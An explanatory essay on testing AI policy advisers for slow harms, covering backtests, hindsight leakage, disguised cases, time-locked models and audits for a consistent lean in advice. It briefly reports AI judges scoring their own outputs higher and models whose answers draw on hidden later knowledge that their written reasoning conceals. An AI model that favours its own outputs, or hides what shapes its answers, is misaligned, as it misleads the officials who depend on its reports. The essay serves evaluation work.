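In 1997 Quebec began offering childcare at five dollars a day, whatever the parents earned, and by 2000 all children under five were eligible. The economists Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan compared changes in Quebec with those in the rest of Canada. In their first study, published in 2008, the share of mothers in two-parent families who had jobs rose by almost 8 percentage points more in Quebec. Pierre Fortin's team estimated that the policy had put about 70,000 more mothers in work by 2008.

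The first study also found more aggression and anxiety in young children. It suggested that families "became more strained with the introduction of the program", as quoted by the Fordham Institute, an education think tank. *The Long-Run Impacts of a Universal Child Care Program* (Baker, Gruber and Milligan, 2019), by the same economists, reports that the behavioural problems lasted into the school years. It also reports that young people who had more access to the childcare as children had worse health, lower life satisfaction and higher crime rates. An earlier version, *Non-Cognitive Deficits and Young Adult Outcomes*, reports that the rise in crime was concentrated among boys and that the programme had little effect on test scores.

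The late results did not overturn the early ones. An evaluator who looked only at jobs and test scores would have approved the programme, but also asking about behaviour would have given them a warning within a few years.

Other researchers who used much the same national survey are less pessimistic. Michael Kottelenberg and Steven Lehrer found that the harm was greatest for children who started youngest, and that some children of single parents benefited. Catherine Haeck, Laëtitia Lebihan and Philip Merrigan found that much of the early harm faded once children were at school. If they are right, Quebec's main mistake may have been offering babies the same service as four-year-olds.

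The crime finding is the most disputed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Measuring the Long-Term Effects of Early, Extensive Day Care* acknowledges that crime rates are lower in Quebec than in the rest of Canada. This doesn't refute the study, which measured how the gap changed. But without a lottery, anything else that changed youth crime in Quebec alone, such as a shift in how police dealt with teenagers, would look like an effect of childcare.

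### Moving to Opportunity: late results that were better

Late results can also show benefits from a programme that seemed to have failed. Between 1994 and 1998, the US government ran a lottery among about 4,600 families in public housing in five cities. One group won vouchers they could use only in low-poverty neighbourhoods, a second got ordinary housing vouchers, and a third got no voucher.

For years, studies found no significant economic benefit from moving to a better area. *The Impacts of Neighborhoods on Intergenerational Mobility*, a set of slides on later research, lists studies from 2001, 2003 and 2011 with this result. Adults who moved had better mental health and felt safer, but they earned no more.

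*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) then used tax records to study the children as adults. Those who moved to a low-poverty neighbourhood before age thirteen were more likely to go to college and less likely to become single parents. In their mid-twenties they earned about 31% more than similar people whose families had received no voucher. Those who moved as teenagers did slightly worse than if they had stayed, perhaps because the move disrupted their schooling and friendships.

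The earlier evaluations could measure adult earnings only for participants who had moved as teenagers, because a child who moved at five in 1997 was only nineteen in 2011. People whose results come first may differ systematically from those whose results come later. In the study-grant example, too, the first births an evaluator could count would be to women who have children young, and their family sizes might be a poor guide to those of women who wait until thirty-five.

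The large gains are uncertain too, because Chetty and colleagues split the children by age after earlier analyses had found no overall economic effect. Searching through enough subgroups will usually turn up an apparent effect by chance. But they had a reason to expect the gains to differ by age, and separate data on five million movers across the United States also showed that children gain more from a better neighbourhood the longer they live in it.

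### Tanzania: planned change without a comparison group

Governments have attempted far larger changes without a lottery. In 1967 Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, called on farmers who lived on scattered plots to move into villages, where they could farm together and the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water. The move was meant to be voluntary, and by 1973 only about 15% of the population lived in such villages. Nyerere then made moving compulsory. Over the next three years officials moved at least five million people, in some places burning houses so that nobody could go back.

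The political scientist James Scott made Tanzania's villagisation programme one of the main cases in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials liked to put villages along roads, in straight rows. Scott reports that about 60% of the villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming, and that many people had to walk long distances to usable fields. Harvests fell, and the country had to import large amounts of food.

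Scott argues that officials can manage only what they can record, so they rely on maps, registers and standard categories. These leave out whatever varies from place to place, such as which corner of a field floods or which crop survives a late rain. Scott calls this practical knowledge *metis*, a Greek word for skill that people gain from experience and can't fully write down. Most official plans work only because people use such knowledge to fill the gaps. Workers can halt a factory by following every rule exactly, because the written rules aren't enough to run it. A scheme fails when the government mistakes its records for the whole situation and has the power to stop people from adjusting.

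A World Bank mission advised Tanzania in 1961 that people who moved to new areas would be more open to change. In Scott's view, moving would turn skilled farmers into beginners, because much of what they knew was about the land they had left.

Scott also describes how, from the late eighteenth century, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and sell. The first crop grew extremely well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up, and a forester who praised that harvest would have been reporting it accurately. The second crop often did badly, with losses of 20–30%, and the damage took about a century to become clear.

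Critics have challenged both Scott's explanation and his choice of cases. In *High on Modernity?* (2007), Leander Schneider argues that Tanzania suffered from too little expert planning. Officials moved people in a hurry, often without proper surveys, because their superiors wanted quick results. Schneider mainly blames leaders who thought they knew what was good for farmers and would not listen to objections. The economist Brad DeLong thinks that Scott largely repeats Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because knowledge is scattered, but does not accept Hayek's conclusion in favour of markets.

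Drought and the 1973 rise in oil prices also hurt Tanzania, and without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the food shortage villagisation caused. Schooling and literacy also improved greatly in the 1970s, and it is cheaper to build a school for a village than for scattered farms. Scott picked famous failures, but vaccination campaigns and state pensions also depend on standard records, and many of them work well. Scott accepts this, and blames disasters on a combination of simplified records, excessive confidence in planning, a state willing to use force and a public too weak to resist.

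The study grant involves no force, so Scott's full theory doesn't predict that it will fail, but the point about records still applies. An AI adviser is trained mostly on written text, so it may have no information about arrangements that people never write down, such as a grandmother looking after the children for free as long as her daughter lives nearby.

### What participants' approval was worth

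McCord's research assistants heard a great deal of praise for the counsellors. Some men said the counsellors had kept them out of prison. In her 1989 presidential address to the American Society of Criminology, *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts* (McCord, 1990), McCord reported that two-thirds of respondents felt the programme had helped them. No equivalent survey covers all the participants in the other programmes, but what people did gives some idea of how they felt.

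| Programme | Sign of approval or disapproval | Late result |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge-Somerville | Two-thirds of respondents said it had helped | Worse health and more reoffending in middle age |
| Tennessee pre-kindergarten | More applicants than places | Lower test scores and worse behaviour by sixth grade |
| Quebec childcare | Heavy use by parents, but signs of strain at home | More mothers in work, worse behaviour in some children |
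| Moving to Opportunity | Adults who moved felt safer | No gain in adults' earnings, large gains for those who moved young |
| Tanzanian villages | Few people moved until the state forced them | Poor harvests, better access to schools |

Approval was a poor guide to late results. In Tennessee it stayed high even after the first bad results, and most districts still had a waiting list, according to *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, a report on the sixth-grade results. Parents had good reasons to apply, including free care for five and a half hours a day. They could see their child learning letters, but not how the same child would have done in sixth grade without the programme. Similarly, each of the men in Massachusetts knew that his counsellor had been kind and how his own life had turned out, but he had never met the boy he was paired with for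 comparison.

In three of the programmes, the people who approved were parents, who chose the preschool, childcare or neighbourhood, but the late results that mattered most were their children's. In the study-grant example, many of the people affected have not even been born.

People who refuse a programme may reveal more about its harms than satisfied participants do. The Tanzanians who stayed on their land for six years despite official encouragement to leave knew what they would lose. This is only one case, and people also refuse good things, such as vaccines. Still, a ministry could ask the half of each cohort that turns down the study grant why they did so. If many say they want to stay near their parents because they hope to have children soon, that would be an early clue to an effect that the satisfied students would not mention.

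### How often early and late results disagree

These programmes are famous partly because their results were surprising. A tutoring scheme whose small benefit shrank slightly over time would not have become famous. An evaluator who learned only from famous cases would expect reversals far too often.

Hart and colleagues give a better estimate. They looked for every randomised trial of a childhood programme that had measured both children's skills when the programme ended and how they fared as adults. They found 29 programmes, including home visits by nurses, preschools, smaller classes and efforts to prevent drug use. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's results vary. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is roughly equivalent to a rise of 3 percentage points in the share of young people who go to college.

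The average effect was 0.14 when the programmes ended, 0.07 six to twelve months later, 0.06 in the second year and 0.04 in adulthood. Most programmes had positive average effects both at the end and in adulthood, although a few were negative at one point or both. Benefits therefore usually shrink. A change from benefit to harm, as in Tennessee, seems much less common.

Hart and colleagues also tested whether programmes with better early results had better adult results. Their best-fitting line was

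adult effect = 0.03 + 0.13 × early effect

The predicted adult effect is 0.03 for a programme with no early effect, and only 0.07 for one with an early effect of 0.3, about twice the average. Even this weak relationship could be due to chance, and it depends heavily on the Perry Preschool, a small 1960s programme with unusually large effects at both stages. Without Perry, the slope drops from 0.13 to 0.04. Leaving out a different programme instead raises it to 0.21, so the true strength of the relationship is quite uncertain.

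Waiting a little longer to measure effects seems to help. Effects measured one to two years after a programme ended predicted adult effects much better (0.94 rather than 0.13), but only 13 programmes had such measurements. In *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026) found that the immediate effects of a preschool maths course strongly predicted its effects a year later. The two findings are compatible because predicting the same skill after one year is much easier than predicting someone's job or health at thirty.

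Lasting benefits are hard to predict. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey) examined 87 trials and found that effects faded in most of them, and that the obvious features of the programmes explained little of the difference between those whose effects faded and those whose effects lasted. *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues) found that fading was especially marked where the initial effects were large.

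Even these figures probably don't represent all programmes. Few researchers get funding to follow children for decades, and those who do may have had promising early results. Hart and colleagues checked for this and found that early effects in their 29 programmes were, if anything, slightly smaller than in a wider set of trials, which is reassuring. But they measured adult outcomes an average of about 14 years after the programmes ended, and at most 49 years after, while the harm statement for the study grant covers 90 years.

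A trial that assigns individuals by lottery also can't detect a harm that falls on both groups equally, such as the study grant's effect on pensions. To measure that effect, the ministry would have to compare whole regions or countries.

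## Testing an adviser on past decisions

In a *backtest*, evaluators give a new adviser a past decision with only the information available at the time, then compare its advice with what later happened. The ministry in the study-grant example could run a backtest in a few weeks, but would have to wait about 27 years to learn whether the grant had lowered completed fertility.

### The procedure

Evaluators first choose an equal number of decisions that turned out well and badly. One programme can supply both kinds. When South Korea began promoting family planning in 1962, families were large, and an adviser had little reason to object. By 1988 fertility was well below replacement level, but the government was still running the programme. An adviser that gives the same answer for both years is reacting to the topic rather than the evidence.

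For each harmful case, the evaluators write an answer key before they run the test. It lists the mechanism that caused the harm, the people it affected and an indicator that would have shown the problem early.

They then assemble the evidence. *ForeSci* (2026), which tests how well AI agents judge the future direction of AI research, is a good model. Each question has a cutoff date. The agent cannot search the web and can use only a closed library of papers published by that date, and only the scorers can see the later papers. *Hindcast* (2026) similarly freezes the available information for questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

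The file should give statistics as officials first published them. South Korea's fertility rate for 1985, for example, was higher in the figures available in 1988 than in later data, so a file with the later figure would give the adviser a warning that readers at the time didn't have. The people who assemble the file also have hindsight. Someone who knows how China's one-child policy ended will include Liang Zhongtang's two-child proposal but may leave out others that have been forgotten. A mechanical rule, such as including every article on population from certain journals over the previous five years, reduces this bias.

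Evaluators should ask the adviser the same question the government was asking, such as how to slow population growth enough to meet an income target. The question shouldn't mention risks or unintended effects. Evaluators should repeat the question in several separate sessions, because a language model can answer it differently each time.

Scorers who don't know how each case turned out then read the advice. They count it as a warning only if it names a mechanism, the people affected and an indicator to watch. For South Korea in 1988, a good answer would say that fertility could stay below replacement level while population momentum hid the fall, and that a smaller generation would have to support a larger retired one. It would also advise the government to track completed fertility and set a level at which to stop the policy. "There may be unintended demographic consequences" would score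 nothing. The scorers must apply the same rule to the harmless cases, where a specific warning is a false alarm. Afterwards, the evaluators check the warnings in the harmful cases against the answer key.

If the adviser misses a harm, the evaluators can start a new session and ask directly about long-run effects. If the adviser then identifies the harm, it had the knowledge but didn't mention it unprompted, and the ministry can correct that by adding the same question to every request.

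### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when an adviser's knowledge of later events inflates its score in a backtest. A current model's training data describe how the one-child policy ended, so its warning against the policy may only repeat what historians have written since. Forecasting tests can avoid leakage by using events that happened after the model was trained. This is rarely possible with slow harms, because a decision with a thirty-year record dates from the 1990s or earlier.

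*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes less obvious forms of leakage, including questions that give away their own answers. If a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade the prediction, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. At least 10% of the questions in one published forecasting set were trivial for this kind of reason. Similarly, an adviser asked about a 1930s counselling scheme for boys could guess that people still discuss it because something went wrong.

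Search tools can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only during the pandemic. Web pages also change without getting a new date. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured the effect of leaks in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* by splitting each model's reasoning into single claims, checking when each became public, and weighting each claim by how far it moved the prediction. Giving three models a date-filtered search raised the leaked share from 1–5% to 5–13%. Checking every claim and removing the leaked ones then cut that share by 83–89%. Using a closed file instead of search avoids most of these leaks.

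Even partial leakage can greatly improve a score. Suppose an adviser with no later knowledge would have given a 20% chance that China's fertility would stay very low after the one-child policy ended. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Fertility did stay very low, so the outcome counts as 1 and the adviser's error is 0.8², or 0.64. If leaked knowledge raises its forecast to 60%, halfway to the truth, the error falls by 75%, to 0.4², or 0.16.

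That rule comes from *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026). Their analysis also implies that leakage inflates scores most when an outcome surprised people and the training data covered it well. The most famous policy failures are therefore the worst test cases, and a little-known provincial programme would be better.

The usual test for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its training ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions settled after each model's training, so that no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still looked as if they had seen the answers. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their training ended, which helps them with events soon afterwards. Zhang and Stadie conclude that evaluators can't separate leakage from skill using scores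 alone and need an outside reference, such as a comparable model that can't have seen the outcomes.

Evaluators could use new results from old programmes to test an adviser on outcomes that were not in its training data. For example, they could ask the adviser today how the children in the Tennessee pre-kindergarten lottery will fare as adults, and score the answer when researchers publish the results. Only a few such cases will arise each year. Paleka and colleagues advise treating a model's release date, not its stated training cutoff, as the limit of what it could know, because stated cutoffs are unreliable.

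### Disguised cases

An evaluator can try to stop the adviser from recognising a case by changing its names, dates and numbers. Dividing every population figure by 16 turns the China of 1980 into a country of 61 million people whose planners fear it will reach 269 million. Fertility and the age structure stay the same, so the reasoning that should lead to a warning still applies. Finance researchers have used a similar method, hiding company names so that a model can't recall how the shares performed.

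Dates need particular care. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study using central-bank texts, found that larger modern models could recall outcomes from a date alone.

The features that define a case are the hardest to hide. A limit of one child per couple points to China whatever the country is called, and replacing it with a tax on third children would change the policy and its effects. After the test, the evaluator can ask the adviser in a new session which real case the description resembles, and discard any case it identifies. This catches obvious recognition, but what the adviser learned about a case can still influence its answer even when it can't name the case.

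Comparing one pair of answers, with and without the disguise, can also miss the disguise's effect. In a test of *S²-MAS* (2026), a framework for simulating how households respond to policy, changing the year in a policy description from 2018 to 2031 changed none of the models' choices. However, one model had answered "cannot determine" to every question, so its answers couldn't have revealed any effect, and the probabilities that a larger model gave to its possible answers did shift. Evaluators should therefore run each version many times and compare how often the adviser gives a warning.

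Disguised cases have the advantage of testing the adviser the ministry will use. If the adviser warns about the disguised version, it is less likely to be doing so because it recognised the case. If it doesn't warn, the evaluator should check whether the disguise removed information the adviser needed.

### Telling or training a model to ignore the future

The simplest remedy is to tell the adviser to use only what people knew in 1979. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested such instructions on nine models with about 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions were resolved before any of the models finished training, and others after all of them had. The models did much better on the first group, and telling them to ignore everything after 2022 removed only 48% of that advantage.

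The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Population policy is presumably closer to politics. Some of the remaining advantage may come from legitimate knowledge of recent events, for the reason Zhang and Stadie give, so the 52% left over may overstate leakage.

Li and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning. About 98% of it contained no reference to later events, yet the advantage remained, and it was larger in models trained to reason. An evaluator therefore can't rule out leakage by reading the adviser's explanation. Asking the adviser to write like an official of the period probably won't help either. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period prose did not make its output match the style of the time.

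Training reduces visible leakage further. In *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), a model writes several answers to the same question and lists its evidence with dates. Accuracy counts towards the reward only if no answer in the group uses evidence from after the cutoff. Otherwise, each answer's reward depends only on how many leaked claims it contains: 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. In tests of two models on ranking stocks and predicting athletes' salaries and court decisions, the proportion of leaked claims fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

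That is a clear improvement, but a policy memo may contain many claims. If each of 30 claims has an independent 2% chance of leaking later knowledge, there is a 45% chance that at least one does. The measure also covers only what a model writes, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that later knowledge can affect an answer without appearing in it.

The share rankings give some reason to suspect this. A random ranking would average about 0.5. After training, one model scored 0.625 on a past period, but the untrained version scored 0.476 on a recent period whose results it couldn't know. Zhang and Stadie interpret the higher score as skill. It could also reflect hidden leakage, or shares that were easier to rank in the earlier period.

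TEMPO requires access to a model's internal parameters, which many commercial suppliers don't provide. It also produces a modified model, so a ministry that tests the modified version but uses the original still doesn't know how the original behaves.

### Time-locked models

A *time-locked model* is a language model trained only on text written before a fixed date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one, TypewriterLM, on about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. A team of economic historians trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Three members of that team, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a modern model.

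*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. An evaluator could give this model a proposal similar to Sweden's 1934 sterilisation law and check whether it raises Punnett's objection, based on his 1917 calculation, that sterilisation would reduce recessive conditions only slowly. If it does, the objection was probably available to a well-read adviser of the time, and a modern AI adviser could reasonably be expected to raise it too.

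If the time-locked model missed the harm, the evaluator would learn much less, because these models are weak. Luo and colleagues asked their model about important events from before 1913, and its best version gave the right year and a correct explanation for only 6% of them. The talkie model scored 35% on events before its own cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats its time-locked models' performance as a lower bound on what was predictable. Larger models may help. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a trillion tokens substantially narrowed the gap with ordinary models.

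Time-locked models can also pick up information from after their cutoff dates. TypewriterLM's training data included information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the cleaning process had dated some journals by their first volume. An early version of talkie had picked up information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Levine and colleagues also used Claude, a modern model, to judge talkie's answers during training, which led the early version to write in lists, like a modern website. A search tool can also supply later information. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that a time-locked model needs a search system locked to the same date.

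A time-locked model can learn only from text that survived. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training data came from Harvard Library's books. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, warns that the written record is a biased sample of how people behaved. Women pressed into signing sterilisation forms probably left far fewer books than the doctors who recommended the operation.

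Many of the most useful cases also fall between the available cutoffs. Ranke-4B's latest cutoff is 1946, and the yearly models from He and colleagues start with a cutoff of 1999. China's one-child policy, South Korea's and Singapore's programmes and Quebec's childcare all began between those dates.

| Remedy | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised cases | Whether the deployed adviser finds the harm in a case it doesn't seem to recognise | Famous cases are hard to disguise |
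| Instructions or training | How its advice changes when it tries to avoid later evidence | Later knowledge can still shape the answer |
| Time-locked models | Whether text from the time made the harm foreseeable | They don't show how the deployed adviser behaves |

A ministry should rely mainly on disguised cases, because it needs to evaluate its own adviser. Time-locked models are more useful for deciding which harms the adviser could fairly have been expected to foresee.

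### What a warning is worth

Suppose the ministry tests its adviser on 20 harmful and 20 harmless cases. The adviser flags 15 of the harmful ones, or 75%, and 8 of the harmless ones, or 40%. This sounds fairly good, but most real proposals are probably harmless. If 5% of them would cause a slow harm, 1,000 proposals would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
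| Harmless | 380 | 570 | 950 |
| Total | 417.5 | 582.5 | 1,000 |

Only 37.5 of the 417.5 warnings are right, or about 9%. If each review takes two days, reviewers would spend 835 days checking the warnings and find 37.5 harmful proposals, or about 22 days for each. Reviewing every proposal would take 2,000 days and find all 50, or 40 days for each, assuming reviewers never miss a harm. The warnings therefore save time, but a quarter of the harmful proposals would get no review.

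Reducing false alarms would help more than catching every harm. If the adviser flagged all 20 harmful cases and still flagged 8 harmless ones, about 12% of its warnings would be right. If it still caught 15 but flagged only 2 harmless ones, 28% of its warnings would be right.

The ministry also needs to know how much of the score came from leakage. Suppose it repeats the test with disguised cases, and the adviser flags 9 harmful cases instead of 15, with 8 false alarms as before. Then fewer than 6% of the adviser's warnings would be right, which is hardly better than picking proposals at random.

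Nobody knows what share of real proposals would cause a slow harm. With the original scores, about 2% of warnings would be right if the share were 1%, and 32% if it were 20%. Even if few warnings are right, they can still be useful, because the right response may take little effort. For the study grant, the response could be to introduce it in some regions first and keep the others as a comparison group. But if every warning leads to a long inquiry, reviewers who repeatedly find nothing may stop reading later warnings properly.

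### Few cases, and disputed ones

Forty cases are too few for precise results. If the adviser flags 8 of 20 harmless cases, its underlying false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 22% to 61%. Even if it catches 75% of harms, the share of its warnings that are right could then be from 6% to 15%. A small sample can also make leakage hard to detect. *Reading or Remembering?* found that models had stored past outcomes, but its forecasting comparison had too little data to show whether the models used them.

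More cases would help, but long follow-ups are rare. The 29 childhood trials that Hart and colleagues found could supply some harmless cases, though none was a national population policy. Many other programmes look harmless, but perhaps nobody has checked them for long-term harm.

Evaluators also choose cases with hindsight. Paleka and colleagues note that test questions written from old news over-represent events that happened, because newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen. Similarly, historians write about disasters and the occasional triumph but overlook modest programmes with modest effects. An evaluator could reduce this bias by picking programmes at random from a list made at the time, such as every new programme in a 1975 budget, and only then finding out what happened to them.

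Evaluators may still be unsure whether a case belongs in the harmful group. Experts dispute how many births the one-child policy prevented, and Singapore's fertility was falling before its programme began. An adviser that predicted little effect on births might have been right, but would lose points if the answer key attributed the decline to the policy. Evaluators should mark such cases as disputed and report the score with and without them. If the adviser passes only when the disputed cases are included, the ministry shouldn't treat the result as a pass.

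## Looking for a consistent lean across many recommendations

An adviser that does well on past decisions can still have a lean, and a reviewer who reads one memo at a time won't find it. Suppose the ministry in the study-grant example asks its adviser 60 questions over several years, on grants, housing, transport and childcare. Each question has two reasonable options, one of which would lower completed fertility by 0.01 children per woman compared with the other. The ministry's harm statement sets the threshold at 0.1, so no single choice comes close. An even-handed adviser would pick the fertility-lowering option about 30 times. If this adviser picks it 42 times, the ministry always follows its advice, and the effects add up, completed fertility will be 0.12 lower than under the even-handed adviser, which is over the threshold.

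Officials who see one answer at a time can't notice a consistent lean across many. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents that represent people's wishes. Training influences what the agents say, but individual users can't see that influence because they don't know how whole groups of agents behave.

### How to run the audit

An auditor can look for a lean in four steps.

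1. Collect decisions on which experts are evenly split. If nearly all experts favour one option, an adviser that agrees with them has shown knowledge, not a lean.
2. Code each option by whether it would raise or lower the outcome in the harm statement. Two people should do this separately, without seeing the adviser's answers, and drop any question on which they disagree.
3. Put every question to the adviser several times in separate sessions, listing each option first half the time. Record the option it chooses most often.
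4. Count how many of the recorded choices point each way, and compare the count with what chance would produce.

As in a backtest, an auditor needs to ask each question more than once. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models rank homeless households by priority for help, and the same model produced very different rankings on different runs. But an auditor who asks 60 questions ten times each still has 60 data points, and treating the 600 answers as separate data points would make even a small imbalance look significant.

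The order in which options are listed can affect a model's recommendations more than the bias an auditor is looking for. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested five models for demographic bias in hiring, lending and triage, and found none that remained significant after statistical correction. The largest effect came from a candidate's position in the list. The study recommends using several question formats and a planted control, which is a case where the auditors know there is a bias to find. For example, the ministry could instruct a copy of its adviser to favour small families and check that the audit detects this bias.

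An AI system could help code the recommendations, but it should not be the one that gave the advice. Edwards and colleagues, who built the benchmark of official recommendations, found that two of their three AI judges scored their own outputs higher.

### What 42 out of 60 shows

If the adviser had no lean, each choice would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 42 heads in 60 tosses is

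P = [C(60, 42) + C(60, 43) + … + C(60, 60)] ÷ 2^60 ≈ 0.0013

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to pick k tosses out of 60. That is between one and two in a thousand. An auditor who would have been just as worried about a lean the other way should double it, to about 2.7 in a thousand. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, although the adviser's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 80%.

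An audit of this size will often miss a smaller lean. By the usual 5% standard, at least 39 of the 60 choices must point the same way to count as evidence of a lean. An adviser that favors one side 60% of the time would reach 39 only about a quarter of the time, and the auditor would need about 200 questions to detect that lean four times in five. A result close to 30 is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence that the adviser has no lean. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of AI complaint handling, recommends stating in advance how large an effect would matter, then testing whether the true effect is smaller than that.

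A count of 42 doesn't show that anyone intended the lean. The lean may be a by-product of raters' preferences during training. Or more published evidence may support the fertility-lowering options, because researchers can measure earnings more easily than family life.

A consistent lean doesn't show harm either. If each choice changed completed fertility by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the 12 extra choices would lower it by only 0.012. Counting the direction of each choice also ignores the size of its effect, so 18 choices with large effects could outweigh 42 with small ones. And where families are large, as in Matlab in 1977, many people would welcome a lean toward lower fertility.

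### When the count misleads

The comparison with a coin assumes the questions are independent. Suppose the 60 questions are 20 dilemmas in three versions each, and the adviser always answers all three alike. Then 42 out of 60 amounts to 14 out of 20, which a fair coin would match or exceed about 6% of the time. Counting each dilemma once fixes this. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) similarly tests its results across whole policies as well as individual cases.

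A biased expert panel can make a neutral adviser appear to lean. If the panel's members favour large families, they will split evenly only where the case for the fertility-lowering option is unusually strong, so a neutral adviser might choose that option 60% of the time. It would then score 42 or more in about 7% of audits, rather than 0.13%. A panel that favours small families could hide a real lean in the same way. The auditor should therefore recruit experts from several fields and ask about their own views on family size beforehand.

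An adviser that prefers existing policy can also appear to lean in one direction. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three and Mistral Large on eight, far fewer than chance would produce. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where a yes was progressive and 94% of those where a yes was conservative, so it seemed averse to change of any kind. If the fertility-lowering option were the existing policy in 42 of the ministry's 60 questions, an adviser that always preferred existing policy would choose that option 42 times. The auditor should balance the questions so that each direction is the existing policy equally often.

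### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor can learn more by repeating the questions and changing only the time horizon, which is the most useful thing to vary for slow harms. The auditor asks all 60 questions with instructions to judge the results over 1, 5, 30 and 90 years. Suppose that at 90 years, 15 choices switch away from the fertility-lowering option and 3 switch towards it, which reduces the count from 42 to 30. Only the 18 changed answers matter for this comparison. If each were equally likely to switch in either direction, at least 15 would switch away from the fertility-lowering option about four times in a thousand.

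That pattern would suggest an omission, which the ministry could correct by stating the time horizon in every request. If the count stayed at 42 throughout, the adviser might lack information about the effects on births, or might give them little weight.

An auditor can look for a consistent lean by stating each policy's predicted effects in the question. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) used this approach on 640 economic policy scenarios, running each 100 times while varying the predicted effects on growth, unemployment, inequality, government debt and other outcomes. It concluded that the advice leaned left. An auditor could add a predicted change in completed fertility to these effects and see how large it must be before the recommendation changes.

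Changing the country shows whether the adviser adapts to local conditions. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had four models divide a social budget among twelve areas, six times each for Spain and Germany. Only Claude Sonnet 4 changed its budget much between the two countries, giving pensions 25.6% in Spain and 19.7% in Germany. GPT-4o gave them 7.9% and 8.0%.

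On average the models gave about 15% of the budget to pensions, which receive 40–45% of actual social spending, and nearly 9% to housing, which receives about 2%. Part of the pension gap is misleading, because the models also had to fund education, which the actual shares leave out. That can't explain the housing result, since funding extra areas should have reduced housing's share too. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models' allocations reflect public debate, where housing gets far more attention than its share of the budget. If so, an AI adviser may well neglect slow harms, which by definition few people are discussing yet.

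Auditors should also vary who is asking, for example by presenting the same facts as coming from an education minister, a students' union and an association of large families. Researchers have tested AI financial advice similarly, by randomising gender labels. Advice should change when the facts change, so auditors should include some questions with altered facts as a check. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, changing the facts of a complaint moved decisions much more than changing the writer's style. Rewriting every complaint in a standard style narrowed one model's style gaps but reversed two of another model's, so a ministry that adopts such a fix has to repeat the audit.

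Language is probably the most important variation in wording. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models answered questions on 24 political issues under five prompting strategies. Their stance stayed the same in 118 of 216 cases, and switching the language changed it most. An auditor can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the effect varies by topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that one gap between languages had the same direction in all 11 models on public transport, but narrowed or reversed on other topics.

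In Barmettler's test, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of referenda, but Mistral Large did so on only 50%. Mistral's yes rate rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. A ministry using such a model could get different advice depending on the language of the request.

In every run, the auditor should also record which long-run effects the adviser mentions without being asked. If the adviser mentions rents 35 times across 60 memos but births only twice, the ministry knows it will have to ask about births.

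### Asking for a longer view

An adviser that neglects the long run might only need instructions to think further ahead. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. In political theory, a *delegate* votes as the people it represents would vote, and a *trustee* uses its own judgement about what is good for them.

The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, each with a biography, and wrote proposals on 15 issues. Ten of the issues were contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage. On the other five, including vaccination and carbon emissions, experts largely agree. The researchers also wrote an opposite version of each proposal. They then tested four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each developer.

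As a delegate, a model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored the voter's wellbeing from 0 to 100 with and without the proposal. In one version it gave a score for each of six five-year periods, u₀ to u₅, which the researchers combined as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

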